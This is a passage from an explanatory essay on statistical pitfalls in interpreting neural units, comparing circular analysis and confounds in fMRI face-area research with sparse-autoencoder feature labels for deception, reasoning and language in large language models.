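A simulation with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise produced very high correlations in the same way. With so few people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.7 to pass the simulation's threshold (p < 0.01), so the voxels that pass are certain to have a high average correlation.

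Circular selection can also create a false contrast between two groups. One study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula, a fold deep in the brain, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. A second region, chosen for its correlation in women, showed the opposite pattern. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced both results.

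Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that researchers test every voxel once, correcting for the number of tests, and that the plotted correlation only describes the result, so there is no invalid second step. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results. Lazar's *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations"* (2009) noted that the problem was ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI.

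I think the critics were largely right that a properly corrected search can establish that some voxels correlate with a trait, but Vul and colleagues were right that the correlation measured in the voxels it selects will still be too high.

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), Vul, Nichols and three other researchers each answered the same 14 questions. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size and that researchers should not draw statistical conclusions from them. They also agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common, and that researchers should keep exploring their data.

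They still disagreed about whether to publish circular estimates at all. Kriegeskorte opposed it, while Nichols would allow it if the estimates were clearly labeled. Publishing them was routine at the time. In *The A Team Sets fMRI to Rights*, a blog post about the agreement, Neuroskeptic admitted to plotting such data without a disclaimer.

### Patches for other things in the face area

The dispute over the face area had produced an example a few years earlier. In *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006) scanned the area with voxels one millimeter wide instead of the usual three. They reported small patches highly selective for faces among patches highly selective for other categories. The face patches were more numerous but no more selective than the others. If so, the area's preference for faces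 was only an average over many specialized patches.

Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher replied in 2007 that selecting voxels and measuring their selectivity in the same data can produce such patches by itself. Suppose a voxel responds equally to four categories, and the measured average for each category has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the four measurements will be about 1.0 above the true value, and the other three will be about 0.3 below it. If we label each voxel by its highest category, that category will lead the others by about 1.4, although the voxel has no preference. Across many voxels, every category will have some that appear selective for it, all to about the same degree.

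In fresh scans, each voxel's leading category would lose its advantage unless the preference was real. Small voxels make the problem worse because each contains less tissue and gives a noisier signal.

The journal replaced the article's PDF in December 2006 and published a correction in January 2007, and part of the result was withdrawn. The online abstract still gives the original claim. The correction doesn't establish that the face area responds only to faces, and the studies of car experts suggest otherwise. The original claim may still be partly true, even though the circular analysis was a bad reason to believe it.

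### A hundred selective features made of noise

This mistake is easier to make with an SAE, because there are thousands of features to choose from. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to deception. A researcher runs 50 deceptive and 50 honest prompts, calculates Cohen's d for each feature, and keeps the 100 with the highest values.

We can work out what those 100 will look like:

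1. With n prompts per side and no real difference, d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). For n = 50, that is √0.04 = 0.2.
2. The researcher keeps 100 of 16,384 features, or 0.61%.
3. On a bell curve, the top 0.61% begins 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The lowest d in the selected group is therefore about 2.51 × 0.2 = 0.50.
4. The average of the values beyond that point is the height of the curve there divided by the share beyond it, which is 0.0173/0.0061 = 2.83 standard deviations.
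5. The mean d of the selected features is therefore 2.83 × 0.2 = 0.57.

By Cohen's widely used benchmarks, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. All 100 features would count as medium, and the best one would typically be close to 0.8. An average d of 0.57 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. (Allowing for the fact that the researcher also has to estimate the spread of each feature raises the mean slightly, to 0.58.)

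On 50 fresh prompts per side, the same features would have a mean d of about zero. Roughly half would respond more to honest answers than to deceptive ones. If the features vary independently, the standard error of the mean would be only 0.02, so one rerun would expose the problem.

| Features searched | Prompts per side | Mean d of the top 100 on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 0.57 |
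| 16,384 | 500 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.79 |

More prompts reduce the inflation and larger dictionaries increase it. The noise comes from which prompts the researcher happened to write. The exact numbers will differ for real SAE features, which overlap in what they respond to and don't follow a bell curve. Most of them are inactive on most prompts.

Usually some features do respond to the difference between the two sets. Suppose the true values of d have a standard deviation of 0.2 across features, the same as the noise. The top 100 would then have a mean of 0.80 on the original prompts and 0.40 on new ones. The researcher would correctly conclude that the features are selective but would report twice the true effect.

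Double dipping can also produce a false finding about scope, as in the jealousy study. If the 50 deceptive prompts were all about finance, the researcher might test the 100 noise features on medical prompts, get a mean d of zero, and conclude that the features are specific to financial deception. A fair comparison would use fresh prompts for both topics.

### What fresh prompts can't fix

A held-out test, in which researchers measure a feature on prompts they didn't use to choose it, removes the inflation caused by selection but not a confound that both sets of prompts share. If most of the deceptive prompts have the model play a character, such as a spy or a salesman, and the honest prompts don't, new prompts written by the same method will differ in the same way. A feature that responds to role-play will pass the test, and the researcher will call it a deception feature.

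Here are invented values of d for three features that the researcher might find in one search:

| What the feature responds to | Prompts used to choose it | Fresh prompts, same recipe | Fresh prompts, role-play equally common on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Role-play | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The held-out test in the third column shows that the first feature is noise, but it can't distinguish between the other two. Only the last column can, and the researcher can't fill it in without first thinking of role-play as a rival explanation.

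The truth probes that ranked negated statements backwards are a real example. If researchers had tested them only on new affirmative statements, the held-out results would have strongly supported the wrong label for what the probes detect.

Collecting more prompts of the same kind can make the mistake worse. With 5,000 prompts per side, the best 100 features in the noise example would have a mean d of only 0.06, so nearly every top-ranked feature in a real search of that size would reflect a repeatable difference between the two sets. Many of those differences could be confounds.

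*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists estimation error, which ordinary statistical practice can deal with, separately from measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. Double dipping is an example of estimation error, and confounding is an example of measuring the wrong quantity. In their 2010 joint paper, the five neuroscientists likewise noted that a confirmatory test is valid only as far as its assumptions hold. For a held-out test of a deception feature, the main assumption is that the two sets of prompts differ only in deception.

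Researchers also have to decide which data are independent enough to test on. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so assigning alternate images to the selection and test sets leaves much of the same noise in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting whole scanning runs instead. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to put one version of a story in the selection set and a paraphrase in the test set. If the story is about a lighthouse keeper who lies, a feature that happens to respond to lighthouses will score well on both versions. It is better to keep all the versions of a scenario, including its control, in the same set.

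How much the test data must differ from the selection data depends on the claim. The joint paper requires new volunteers for a conclusion about people in general, but only new scans for a conclusion about the people already studied. By the same reasoning, new scenarios are enough for a claim about deception in one model, while a claim about language models in general needs more models. Prompts from another author or dataset are a stronger test than new prompts written the same way as the originals, and may also separate the concept from a confound that the new source doesn't share.

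### Choices made after seeing the results

Selecting features is only one way to use the data twice. In brain-wave research, the choice is usually which part of the recording to analyze. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study in which the researchers openly chose their time windows after inspecting the difference between conditions. It adds that researchers often alternate for months between looking at the data and testing it, until they can't remember which came first.

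For language models, the most common choice of this kind is probably the layer. A researcher who tests 35 layers at the usual 5% level would have an 83% chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent. Neighboring layers are very similar, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested several components of the activations in every layer of a BERT model with random weights for correlations with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the correlations were significant.

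The same problem can arise when a developer chooses the token position, the number of features to keep or the alarm threshold. If they set a deception detector's threshold to get the best results on the test prompts, the reported accuracy is too high. Picking the probe with the best test score from several also makes the reported accuracy too high.

Choosing the contrast set can also introduce selection bias. Suppose a researcher tries five sets of honest prompts and publishes only the result for the set on which the feature looks most selective. That score is the best of five, so it is biased upward even if each test used new prompts. Reporting all five scores would avoid this bias, and a large difference between them might point to a confound.

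Dividing the data by its starting values can also create a false effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find that an intervention has no overall effect on a group of neurons, then sort the neurons by how active they were before it. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would do this, because some neurons were quiet or active only by chance at the first measurement. A developer could make the same mistake by choosing the prompts on which a model gave its least honest answers, steering the model, and comparing its new answers with the old ones. Some of the improvement would have occurred without steering, so the developer also needs to resample answers from the unsteered model.

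A separate test set protects against selection bias only until someone uses it to make a choice. A researcher who checks the test score, adjusts the layer and checks again has made the test set part of the selection data. One solution is cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and holds out each in turn. This works only if researchers repeat every choice, including the choice of features, without the held-out part. It is simpler to write down all the choices first and then use the test set once.

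### A study that used the same prompts twice, and said so

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for features related to contradiction and paradox in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with an original statement, such as "This sentence is false", three variations on it, and a coherent control. From the SAE's 16,384 features, Lee picked two for each of four labels (coherent, contradiction, paradox and underdetermined), then plotted their activity on the same 85 prompts. Lee described these features as candidates rather than established detectors and reported no p-values for them.

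Lee's caution was justified, because even the most striking candidate, feature 753, could be due to chance. It was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on none of the others. If a feature is active on three of the 85 prompts at random, the chance that all three are paradoxes is about 5%. So if 40 features were active on exactly three prompts, we would expect about two of them to look like this by luck. The families make this more likely still, because a feature that responds to one statement will often respond to its variations.

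Lee treated the probes more strictly. The probe that separated coherent from incoherent statements was tested only on families left out of its training. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) reached 0.79 at layer 18, where guessing would give 0.5. A test that shuffled the labels within families gave p = 0.0005, or 0.0175 after multiplying by the 35 depths Lee tried. This is good evidence that the activations contain something related to the labels. But 0.79 is the best of 35 results, so it is probably a little too high, like the correlation in a winning voxel. It is unlikely to be much too high, since accuracy stayed above 0.70 from layer 18 to the last layer.

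The confound is harder to deal with, because every coherent statement in the study is a control and every incoherent one is an original or a variation. Lee points out that the probe could therefore be detecting a statement's role in the experiment instead of its coherence. Holding out whole families doesn't help, because the held-out families have the same structure. Classifiers that used only words, letter sequences or length scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which rules out the simplest differences in wording. But the controls may also describe more ordinary situations. A square drawn inside a circle is more coherent and more familiar than a figure that is a square and a circle at once. To separate coherence from familiarity, Lee could add statements that are strange but coherent, and contradictions about everyday things.

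### How common is it in interpretability?

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read a year's fMRI papers and counted the circular analyses. Nobody seems to have done the same for interpretability. The closest work, such as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, criticizes methods without counting papers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a behavior, doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

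A count would probably have to cover confounds as well. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, studied a different kind of circularity, in which researchers present something already known about the brain as a new discovery because they never checked whether known facts could explain it. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. Researchers who report a new feature without checking whether vocabulary or prompt format explains it take the same risk, even if they split their data properly.

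Auditing papers for double dipping would be fairly easy. For each paper, the auditor would need to know which prompts the researchers used to choose the features, layer and threshold, and which they used for the reported score. Many papers may not include this information, as with the 20 fMRI papers that Kriegeskorte and colleagues couldn't classify. Where the researchers have released their code and prompts, the auditor could also rerun the selected features on fresh prompts to measure how much of each score remains.

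## Searching for inputs that break the label

Balanced prompts and fresh test sets test only the rival explanations that a researcher has already considered. Ronge and colleagues describe a "coffee" feature in Llama 3.1 that activates on coffins, which a researcher would be unlikely to include among the controls. To find such unexpected explanations, researchers have to search for counterexamples, which can be false positives (inputs without the concept that strongly activate the feature) or false negatives (inputs with the concept that leave it inactive).

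### Screening 3.5 million pictures

By 2021, researchers had tested the fusiform face area with hundreds of pictures. A single non-face picture that produced a higher response than any face would have cast serious doubt on the region's name, but nobody can show a volunteer millions of pictures in a scanner. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) therefore built models to predict the brain's responses. They scanned four people for about ten hours each while showing them 185 photographs, each at least 20 times. They recorded responses in the face area, a region selective for places and a region selective for bodies, then fitted a weighted sum of an image network's activations to each region's average response. For photographs and people left out of the fitting, the predicted and real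 responses had a correlation of about 0.82, compared with 0.77 for guesses by professors who study these regions.

The researchers ran the fitted models on about 3.5 million pictures and looked at the 5,000 with the highest predicted response for each region. Every one showed the expected category, as did 200 more pictures sampled from each region's top 100,000. When they removed the collection of face photographs and searched again, the face model's top 5,000 still all contained faces, which appeared in pictures of other things. They also used a network to generate pictures to maximize each predicted response, and it produced recognizable faces, places and bodies.

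The researchers had located the face area by its preference for faces, which might have guaranteed this outcome. To check, they used the same kind of localizer pictures to pick "face units" in the image network AlexNet and repeated the search for those units. This time, 85% of the top pictures were not faces, so the search could have exposed a wrong label for the face area. The control also shows that units can pass a standard localizer and still be mislabeled.

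The researchers never scanned anyone looking at the pictures the search selected, so the result depends on the models' predictions. Those models probably work poorly on line drawings and other abstract pictures, so the search could have missed exceptions there. The search also tested only which pictures produce the strongest response. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained models of such regions without any pictures of the region's preferred category, and most of the models still predicted the strongest responses to that category. This fits the earlier finding that face cells respond partly to general visual properties, which a search for the strongest responses would not reveal.

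A large set of targeted controls can help find inputs that break a label. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* used 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions to test the effects of curvature, animacy, size and other properties. Such a set covers the rival explanations that earlier papers proposed, while screening can turn up new ones. Researchers can screen a language model directly, without a stand-in, by running it on millions of passages and recording its activations.

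### One neuron, three meanings

How well screening works depends on how varied the inputs are. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that using a single source of text can be misleading. They gave BERT sentences from four collections and looked at the ones that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

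Anyone who had used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label. This was typical, as neurons had an average of 2.5 different meanings across the four collections. Annotators, who didn't know how the sentences had been chosen, agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and only 14% of the lists of random sentences. An apparent theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

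Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own part of the space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron in 23% to 30% of cases. It did so in all four collections in 1.9% of cases, far less often than in any one collection but far more often than chance would produce.

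*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by taking each neuron's top examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text sources, and checking that they came from at least two sources. This is a sensible minimum, but two sources can still share a style.

### A hundred candidates for reasoning

Many researchers have reported SAE features for reasoning after comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. Such solutions contain reasoning, but also many phrases like "Wait" and "Let's break this down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for counterexamples to these labels in six language models.

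They took 1,000 texts from a collection of reasoning traces, either about hard mathematics or about general questions, and 1,000 ordinary passages from the Pile. They cut each text to 64 tokens, recorded every feature's highest activation in it, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. They then found the words and short phrases that most activated each feature in the reasoning traces and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages, for example by putting three such tokens at the start. They tried eight ways of inserting them and classified each feature by the largest increase in its activation.

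| Model and layer | Mathematics: large effect | Mathematics: any effect | General: large effect | General: any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

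A large effect means a d of at least 0.8 between passages with and without the inserted tokens, and "any effect" means a d of at least 0.2. Ma and colleagues summarize their results as 45% to 90% of features responding to the tokens. That range fits their main experiments, but two additional configurations gave 43%, and two reruns that ranked features differently gave 95% and 96%.

Taking the best of eight methods favors finding an effect, but only slightly. With 500 passages per side, chance alone would push d above 0.2 for fewer than one feature in a hundred, even with eight tries. The bigger concern is how much a small effect means. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, well short of 144. The inserted tokens therefore account for a few very strong activations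 better than for the typical one.

Up to 20 features per configuration that didn't respond to the tokens went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's top tokens and examples to hypothesize what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five pattern-free paraphrases of the reasoning examples. A passage counted as a false positive if its activation was more than half the highest activation on any reasoning example, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

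One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to the phrase "First, I need to". It was just as active when the speaker needed to wipe a table, and it was inactive on a subtraction problem about stamps without the phrase. In the main experiments, Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined as reasoning features. The same was true of 117 features from the three additional models.

### Why sparsity might favor the cue

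Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Training an SAE involves a trade-off between reproducing the activations accurately and using few features. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. They assume that g is random and spread evenly over many directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. The SAE has one feature for each direction, and its penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations, ignoring signs. The best solution then shrinks every activation by λ/2 and sets to zero any that was smaller than λ/2.

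If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, each feature loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length. The varied part starts with the same total squared length on average, but divided among several features.

| Directions that the varied part covers | Typical size in each direction | Share of squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

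With 100 directions, nearly every component is so small that the penalty sets it to zero, even though the SAE has exactly the right features. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

The proof's weak point is the assumption that g averages to zero, which means that pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If a model entered a shared internal state whenever it reasoned, that state would be as stable as the word "wait", and the SAE would keep it for the same reason. The proof explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that takes a different form every time. Whether real models reason this way has to be tested, and Ma and colleagues present the mathematics only as motivation for their experiments.

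### How much the 248 failures establish

Under these strict criteria, a reasoning feature must respond reliably to reasoning, ignore ordinary text that contains its typical phrases, and keep responding when someone rewords the reasoning. The criteria are fair for a feature that researchers want to call "reasoning", but perhaps few labels would meet them. Even the face area would be borderline at a threshold of half the maximum, since its response to cars in car experts may be up to half its response to faces. Inserted words can also be legitimate evidence, because a passage with "therefore" added is somewhat more likely to contain an argument, so a good detector of reasoning might respond a little.

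The AlexNet control showed that the picture search could break a wrong label. Ma and colleagues needed the opposite control, a feature with a well-established label, such as one for French text, that Gemini's search fails to break. They didn't include one, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the features and how much to a search that might break any label.

The published counterexamples vary in quality. Many are convincing, like the stamp problem, which still explains why to subtract. But one false positive describes someone working out which car tire needs air, which is arguably reasoning. One paraphrase lists medical uses of machine learning with no reasoning steps left, so a reasoning feature should stay inactive on it. Gemini also proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict. An independent judge would have made the verdicts more credible.

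The choice of controls may matter most. Passages from the Pile differ from reasoning traces in style, topic and use of the first person, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the passages contain implicit reasoning. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and a genuine reasoning feature is active on every trace and on the 40% of Pile passages that contain an argument. Its d is 1.7. If another feature responds to the style of the traces and is active on 90% of them and 2% of Pile passages, its d is 3.8. The style feature would rank far higher, and the reasoning feature might never make the top 100. Controls written in the same first-person style, but about routine chores, would have favored different candidates.

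The researchers also cut the texts to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which adds to the problem. According to the paper's appendix, they did this by truncation, which would mostly keep the openings, where a model restates the question and announces a plan. Many of the patterns that Gemini found were planning phrases of this kind. A feature for noticing a mistake three paragraphs into a proof would have had little chance to appear. The choice of reasoning traces mattered too. In the six Gemma-3 configurations, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common, so most candidates were unlikely to be general reasoning features.

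Finally, the experiments tested features one at a time. If a model spreads reasoning over many features, much as Haxby and colleagues proposed the brain does with faces and objects, each of those features could fail these tests, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are strong evidence that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning traces and ordinary text doesn't justify calling it a reasoning feature, but much weaker evidence that the models, or even these SAEs, contain no reasoning features.

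### Other ways of looking for reasoning

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated the token insertions on the DeepSeek model and compared the results with a measure that needs no counterexamples. They calculated how much a small change to each preceding token would affect a feature's activation, then how evenly that influence was spread across the tokens. The score is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. Features that had withstood the insertions usually scored higher (AUROC 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the layer and SAE).

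At layer 19, however, the averages were 4.68 bits for those features and 4.38 bits for the ones that tokens activated strongly, equivalent to even spreads over about 26 and 21 tokens. So even a "token-driven" feature usually depends on a lot of context, and the two classes are less distinct than their names suggest.

Lin and colleagues also added a control to the paraphrase test. They compared how much activation a feature kept after a paraphrase of similar length with how much it kept after the original tokens were shuffled. A feature that follows meaning should keep more after the paraphrase, and one that follows particular words should show the reverse. Features that use more context tended to keep more of their activation after paraphrasing, though the correlation was only 0.27.

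The same measure revealed a misleading label in safety research. Another team had selected 25 features by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection and found that 21 of the 25 were active almost exclusively on the first token of the plain prompt. The request comes first only in the plain prompt, so the comparison had mostly found features that respond to position.

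Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide the best evidence that the type of SAE matters. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single tokens, then removed the cue words from backtracking text and tested whether features could still detect it. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait". One of the new SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%. This supports Ma and colleagues' finding about ordinary SAEs but also shows that the activations contain information about backtracking that a sparse feature can capture.

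A study with different controls found contrary results. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions with instructions either to answer directly or to work step by step, and compared feature activations as the answer began. Using the same questions removes the differences in topic and genre that affect the Pile comparison. Strengthening one selected feature in Llama-3.1-8B, only at the first step of a direct answer, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% when the model was asked to work step by step. The feature made no difference on hard science questions, but step-by-step instructions lowered accuracy on them, so that result is weak evidence either way.

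He et al. conclude that the feature triggers reasoning and isn't tied to particular wording. But the steered answers were also about five times as long as the direct ones (83 tokens versus 17), so the feature may make the model write out its working, which then helps it reach the answer. That would be a useful discovery, but the feature wouldn't meet Ma et al.'s definition. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also reports a dedicated set of features for explicit reasoning. It finds that reasoning is coupled with sentence structure, as we would expect if some of those features follow the style.

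*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that such studies answer different questions: how to control a model, what a feature means, and how the model computes. It recommends comparing the answers by varying the cue words independently of the reasoning that a task requires. That means a crossed design with four kinds of text: reasoning with and without the cues, and ordinary text with and without them.

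### When to stop searching

No number of failed attempts to break a label can prove it correct, but researchers have to stop at some point. A failed search is stronger evidence for a label when the same search often breaks wrong ones. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 of their features. Gemini finished with 75% of them within two rounds, and only three (2%) reached the ten-round limit.

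If we assume that all 153 labels were wrong, a wrong label has about a 25% chance of surviving two rounds and a 2% chance of surviving ten. If we also assume that a correct label always survives, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a surviving label is correct:

| Chance that the label is correct before the search | After two failed rounds | After ten failed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 34% |
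| 10% | 31% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

Two rounds are too few. Ten are a reasonable minimum for an already plausible label, such as a language or a topic, but an ambitious label like "reasoning" or "deception" needs more rounds or a better search. These figures apply only to a search as effective as Gemini's was on those features, so researchers should first try their own search on some labels they know to be wrong and some they know to be right. Each round should also test a new idea, because 50 passages about household chores amount to little more than one attempt.

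A developer who wants to use the feature as a detector also needs to know how often ordinary inputs activate it. Measuring this requires a random sample of real inputs, preferably including the kinds that are common in use, such as fiction and coding prompts for a lie detector. If none of n random inputs without the concept activates the feature, the developer can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 6% for 50 inputs and 1% for 300. The formula doesn't apply to passages that someone wrote to break the label, because they aren't a random sample.

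When a counterexample succeeds, the researcher can narrow the label, say from "reasoning" to "first-person planning". The count of failed attempts then restarts at zero, because the new label was chosen to fit the results so far. The report should state the original label, every revision, the thresholds, who or what searched, and the numbers of attempts and successes. It should also give the nearest miss. If the threshold is 50% of the maximum activation, "no false positives in 50 attempts" is much more reassuring when the highest activation was 12% than when it was 49%.

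## Testing selected units by intervention

A label that holds up on new prompts and in a search for counterexamples can still describe only what a unit responds to. A name such as "language unit" also implies that the model uses the unit for language. To test this, researchers ablate the selected units and check whether this harms the named ability more than other damage of the same size does.

### Switching off language units

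In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the sentences and nonwords from the brain localizer. They switched off the units that responded most strongly to sentences, then tested the models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, which covers broader understanding. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units, chosen at random from the rest of each model. The intact models averaged 73.3.

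| Share of units switched off | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

At 1%, accuracy on BLiMP fell from 83% to 59% (guessing gives 50%). Mistral-7B could still complete "The quick brown fox" after losing random units, but after losing language units it mostly repeated the word "fool".

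The difference is far too large to be chance, but there is another possible explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding their values can ruin a model. If the localizer selected these outliers, switching them off would damage everything the model does. This explanation fits well with one result from Gemma-2B, where removing just 46 units lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4.

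AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by their t-values, which don't increase just because a unit's activations are large. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since an outlier could also respond consistently to sentences. Random units are a poor control because a random draw of 46 from about 37,000 will usually miss the outliers. A better control would use units from the same layers with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

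The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Setting it to zero can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, because activations are seldom zero. Some of the damage may come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than from the loss of the unit's information. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the activation with its average or with its value on another prompt.

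Even with perfect controls, the experiment would not show what the units are for. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

### Stories and sums

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the false-belief localizer and a contrast between hard and easy arithmetic, and the results varied from model to model. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered average accuracy on ToMi, a test of where characters believe objects to be, from 64.9% to 60.0%, while removing random units lowered it to 60.1%. Removing the arithmetic units lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics from 37.5% to 34.3%, while removing random units lowered it to 35.7%.

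A lower score can reflect a change in how a model answers rather than a lost ability. Removing Phi-3.5's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy on two-option false-belief questions from 51% to 18%, well below chance, and raised its accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to 98%. The model had probably started naming the object's real location regardless of what the character knew. Removing random units had almost the same effect.

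Jamaa and colleagues ran a larger test with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. They set the top 1% of units to zero and measured accuracy on three tests of reasoning about beliefs and three of mathematics. As controls, they removed the bottom 1% of units or random units, drawn 15 times. Removing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random ones. On all three belief tests, removing the arithmetic units reduced accuracy more than removing the theory-of-mind units.

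The result for the bottom units is less strange given how Jamaa and colleagues selected them. They describe these as the least active units, but their formula selects the units with the lowest t-values, which respond most consistently to the control prompts. In the arithmetic contrast, these units respond more strongly to small numbers than to large ones, and they may well be necessary for mathematics. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control.

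The two contrasts also differed in size, with ten stories per side but 100 sums. Even if no unit had any real preference, the top 1% would show a Cohen's d of at least about 1.1 with ten stories, compared with about 0.33 with 100 sums. A unit with a moderate real preference for false-belief stories could therefore easily rank below units that scored high by chance. The arithmetic units were probably selected more reliably, which may partly explain why removing them did more harm.

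But even reliably selected arithmetic units may not do arithmetic. The easy sums used numbers from 1 to 20 and the hard ones used numbers from 100 to 200, so the test would also select units that respond to three-digit numbers. In the version by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which Jamaa and colleagues adopted, the prompts also include the answers, and the researchers average activations over the whole prompt. A model could process both kinds of prompt without calculating any of the sums.

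These experiments are good evidence that neither contrast reliably finds the units it is supposed to find. They are much weaker evidence that the models have no specialized units for reasoning about beliefs, because a better contrast might find some.

### A narrower contrast for grammar

For each grammatical phenomenon, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used half of 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to select the top 1% of units, and the other half to test the effect of setting those units to zero. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros also lowered accuracy more for the selected units than for random ones, so zeroing alone doesn't explain the effect.

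Models varied widely around this average, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. How consistently the two halves of the data selected the same units was not significantly related to how much damage removing those units did. A contrast can therefore select the same units consistently even when removing them does little damage.

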